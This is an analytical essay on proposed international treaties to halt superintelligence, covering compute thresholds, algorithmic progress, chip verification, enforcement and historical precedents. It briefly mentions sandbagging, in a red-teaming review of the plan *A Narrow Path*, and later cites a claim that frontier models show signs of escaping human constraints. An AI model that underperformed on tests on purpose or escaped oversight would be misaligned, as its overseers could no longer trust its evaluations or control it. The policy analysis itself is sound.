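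A cap on individual training runs would not reduce the number of chips in the world. A company forbidden to do one enormous run could use the same hardware for thousands of small experiments, and would have a strong motive to, since improving efficiency would be its only legal way to get ahead. Progress also comes in jumps, and a regulator would get no warning of the next one. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

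Whether the gains slow therefore depends largely on whether governments restrict research as well as compute. MIRI's plan restricts both. ControlAI relies on lowering the compute limit and on red lines that apply to models of any size. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty required yearly reviews. The AI Safety Board in the later licensing scheme could lower its threshold at any time, but ControlAI's brief for lawmakers includes no timetable for lowering the limit and no requirement to do so.

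To keep up with sixfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, the board would have to cut its licensing threshold from 10^25 FLOP to about 4.6 × 10^22 within three years. That is only about three times the compute EleutherAI's volunteers used to train GPT-J in 2021. The rule would at first apply to a handful of giant companies, but by then it would cover university departments. One reader of the plan by Miotti and colleagues called algorithmic progress the plan's primary weakness, because monitoring large data centres does not stop it.

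### What inspectors could check

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated how ready the tools for a halt were, from low, meaning nobody has a working prototype, to high, meaning no technical obstacle remains. The plans it assessed included *A Narrow Path*.

| Task | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chips through manufacturers and distributors | High |
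| Inspecting data centres from time to time | High |
| Monitoring or restricting work at the data centre | High |
| Watching what AI researchers do | Medium |
| Securing model weights against theft | Medium |
| Building chips that report where they are | Low |
| Building chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Low |

Most of the plans depend on some tools from the bottom of the list. All three researchers work at MIRI and want a halt, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulties. If anything, the rating for monitoring at the data centre looks too high. A month later, Scher told an audience that methods for checking what chips are doing were at an early stage and researchers were not sure which to use.

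To help enforce a ban, chips could report on their own work, but a government that owns the chips could tamper with them. Inspectors could also ask for a record of everything the chips did and rerun a small part of it on other machines. If the results match, the rest of the record is probably accurate too, but this check would not detect chips that the owner never declared.

The third method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, the groups must constantly exchange corrections to the model, whereas answering users' questions takes much less traffic. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 27 minutes over a link that carries a billion bits a second. At that speed, 100,000 exchanges would take five years. But in 2023 a team at Google DeepMind trained small language models whose parts exchanged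 updates only once every 500 steps. If that works equally well for large models, the exchanges would take less than four days in total.

*A Narrow Path* also requires a way to shut models down. One reader worried that a company would hesitate to use it because stopping is expensive. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator instead and letting companies sue if officials used it needlessly. The reader then noticed that, for this, the plan relies on controls built into chips, which do not exist yet.

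Scher thinks governments can find nearly all big data centres, but he is unsure about smaller ones and calls the research ban one of the weak points of the plan. MIRI's team hopes it will help that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the forbidden research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. An interviewer can establish where a scientist works, but it is much harder to find out what the scientist is thinking about, and a good algorithm may be short enough to fit on a page.

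### Three designs for a treaty

All the designs would count chips, but they differ in how much else they would control. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes also limiting how much compute a running AI system may use, to keep it from thinking too fast.

| | Miotti's draft treaty | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | States report large concentrations and negotiate terms for inspectors | Any group of more than 16 H100s goes into a monitored facility | Limits built into the chips themselves |
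| Existing models | Banned above 10^24 | Remain available | Subject to a cap on running them |
| Better algorithms | Lower the threshold | Ban the research | Compute caps and strict liability for the most dangerous systems |
| Who decides | A yearly conference, later an agency | An executive council that starts with the US and China | National governments first, then international agreements |

In his August 2025 talk, Scher described a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and set the limit for unmonitored chips at about eight H100s. The IASEAI paper doubles that limit and puts the United States and China in charge. This is more realistic about power, but other countries would have to accept rules that the two biggest developers could change without them.

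Miotti's design would be both the easiest of the three to sign and the easiest to break, because it leaves the details of inspection for later.

### Reasons to join and reasons to cheat

The United States cannot enforce a ban on superintelligence by itself. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

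The campaigners' main answer is again that governments would comply out of self-interest. A government that believes superintelligence would overpower it would have little need for a treaty, except as reassurance that other governments won't build it either. Inspectors are there for governments that suspect superintelligence can be controlled, which therefore have a motive to cheat.

Governments also have a motive to keep the precursors to superintelligence. ControlAI treats the ability to break into computer systems as a step towards superintelligence, and Miotti reports that the head of the US National Security Agency said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Miotti takes this as a warning, but an intelligence chief could equally see it as a reason to want the model.

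Miotti would answer violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. These measures work better against countries that need foreign chips, and China is trying to make its own. Scher and colleagues would go further by letting members disrupt a prohibited project by other means if sanctions failed. Scher's talk covered the destruction of infrastructure. This might work against a small country, but against China or the United States it could start a war between nuclear powers, and both governments would find the threat hard to believe.

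Apart Research, an AI safety group, held a sprint in June 2025 in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* includes an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who examined six of the plan's policies. He found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, an unfair licensing system and no planning for rare shocks. He also thought states needed more incentives to join the treaty system. The reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted its points about the lack of incentives to join in Phase 0 and about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

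These comments come from one entrant and one reviewer at a short event, but both of the reviewer's points are sound. Giftson proposed oversight starting with chip manufacturing and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. He admitted that even these measures could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

The plan's independent regulators would also fit badly into China's political system, where regulators answer to the Party and local officials protect local firms. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until the central government sent its own inspectors. International inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants in China, so outside checks are possible there. A treaty would do better to require international inspections than independent domestic regulators.

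### What Washington and Beijing have said

The American government acted on powerful AI in 2026 but showed little interest in a treaty. The Trump administration issued an executive order for voluntary reviews of models before release. In June it restricted Claude Fable 5 with export controls that barred foreigners, and Anthropic had to switch the model off. Both measures treat AI as an American asset to guard, and Miotti himself sees little appetite in Washington for international cooperation.

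Chinese officials have said more about the dangers of AI. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month, an essayist for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

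The essay's publication is encouraging for the campaigners, since a government that expected to control superintelligence would have less reason to print it. But publishing an essay doesn't amount to offering to stop developing superintelligence, and President Xi praised open-source AI the same year. Neither government has accepted the inspections that a ban would need.

### Nuclear weapons, germs and clones

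Miotti's favourite precedent is nuclear weapons. He writes that people once said cooperation on them was hopeless too, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. But his ban would forbid creating superintelligence, and efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons have been less successful than efforts to prevent their use. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested bombs, and Israel almost certainly has them. This counts as a fair success for nuclear weapons, but if the campaigners are right about superintelligence, even one failure of the ban would be catastrophic.

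Inspectors have also missed a secret weapons programme. Iraq belonged to the treaty and hid its programme until its defeat in 1991, even though inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Inspectors also have a physical advantage with bombs that they would lack with AI. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of enriched uranium, and nobody has found a way to reduce that to a few grams, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year.

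Scher acknowledges other differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, and a more useful model is usually also more dangerous. He contrasts the $10 billion market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock market value. This overstates the gap, because it compares what are presumably yearly sales with the value of a company. Nvidia's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $130 billion, which is still 13 times the figure for the chemicals.

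He thinks a ban is favoured by one difference from nuclear weapons, which is that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. Biological weapons are the closest comparison, since an epidemic can easily return to the country that started it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them, which had no inspectors, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. Danger to oneself therefore does not prevent cheating, which is an argument for verification and a reason to doubt that self-interest will do much to make countries comply.

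Human cloning looks like a better precedent. Aguirre lists human bioengineering among the things governments have restrained, and no one is confirmed to have cloned a person. Britain banned human cloning in 2001, though the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. But hardly anybody wanted a cloned baby, and no country feared that it would lose a war without cloning. Restraint was weaker where scientists saw more to gain. In 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A court sent him to prison, but only after the girls had been born.

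These cases suggest that a ban can slow a technology's development and make it rarer and more expensive, but none of them completely suppressed such a profitable technology worldwide for decades.

### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own plan. People would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Nobody has a good estimate of the total harm. It would probably build up slowly under their plan, because existing models would stay in use. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that AI's effects arrive only as fast as organisations adopt it, people would spend years getting more out of the models they already had. After a decade or two the harm could be enormous, and it would include deaths from diseases that better models might have helped cure.

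Many people worry more about the growth of state power. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. The possible measures they list include tracking leading researchers' locations and monitoring their computers. A government could use these powers to help silence critics in the field.

MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This argument, like Howard's fear of monopoly, assumes that somebody could control the system, which the campaigners deny. Barnett and colleagues argue more convincingly that governments would need far more intrusive measures if they waited until dangerous models existed.

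The inspections might also never end. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had built up a record of success over several years and other conditions were met, which they accept could take decades. Meanwhile, people would still know how to train models. If algorithms or chips kept improving, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines, so the regime would grow more intrusive the longer it lasted.

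Miotti accepts part of this. He wrote in June that the resources needed to build superintelligence might shrink so much within a few years that monitoring would become impossible, and he concludes that governments must hurry. But his ban is also meant to last beyond those few years. It can do so only if it slows this decline, which would require restricting ordinary research much more than ControlAI has so far proposed.

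### Tests of a ban

Before signing a ban, governments could test how quickly AI training would become more efficient under it. The most informative experiment would give several teams a fixed budget of 10^24 operations per model and measure how much their models improved over a year, with and without limits on the compute for experiments. If efficiency still improved sixfold in a year under both limits, a ban based on compute would fail within a few years. If it improved by a fifth, a 20-year ban would begin to look possible, since at that rate efficiency would improve less than fortyfold over the whole period.

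Two friendly countries could also rehearse the inspections. One would hide a training run among ordinary work in its data centres and a few dozen chips elsewhere, and the other would try to find both. Scher expects inspectors to find the run but miss the chips. If they missed the run too, the United States and China would have no reason to rely on such inspections.

A ban would look more workable if the United States or China let foreign inspectors into even one large data centre, or gave up a model that its own intelligence agencies wanted. It would look much less workable if a small group with no access to monitored chips trained a model that matched the best models of 2026.
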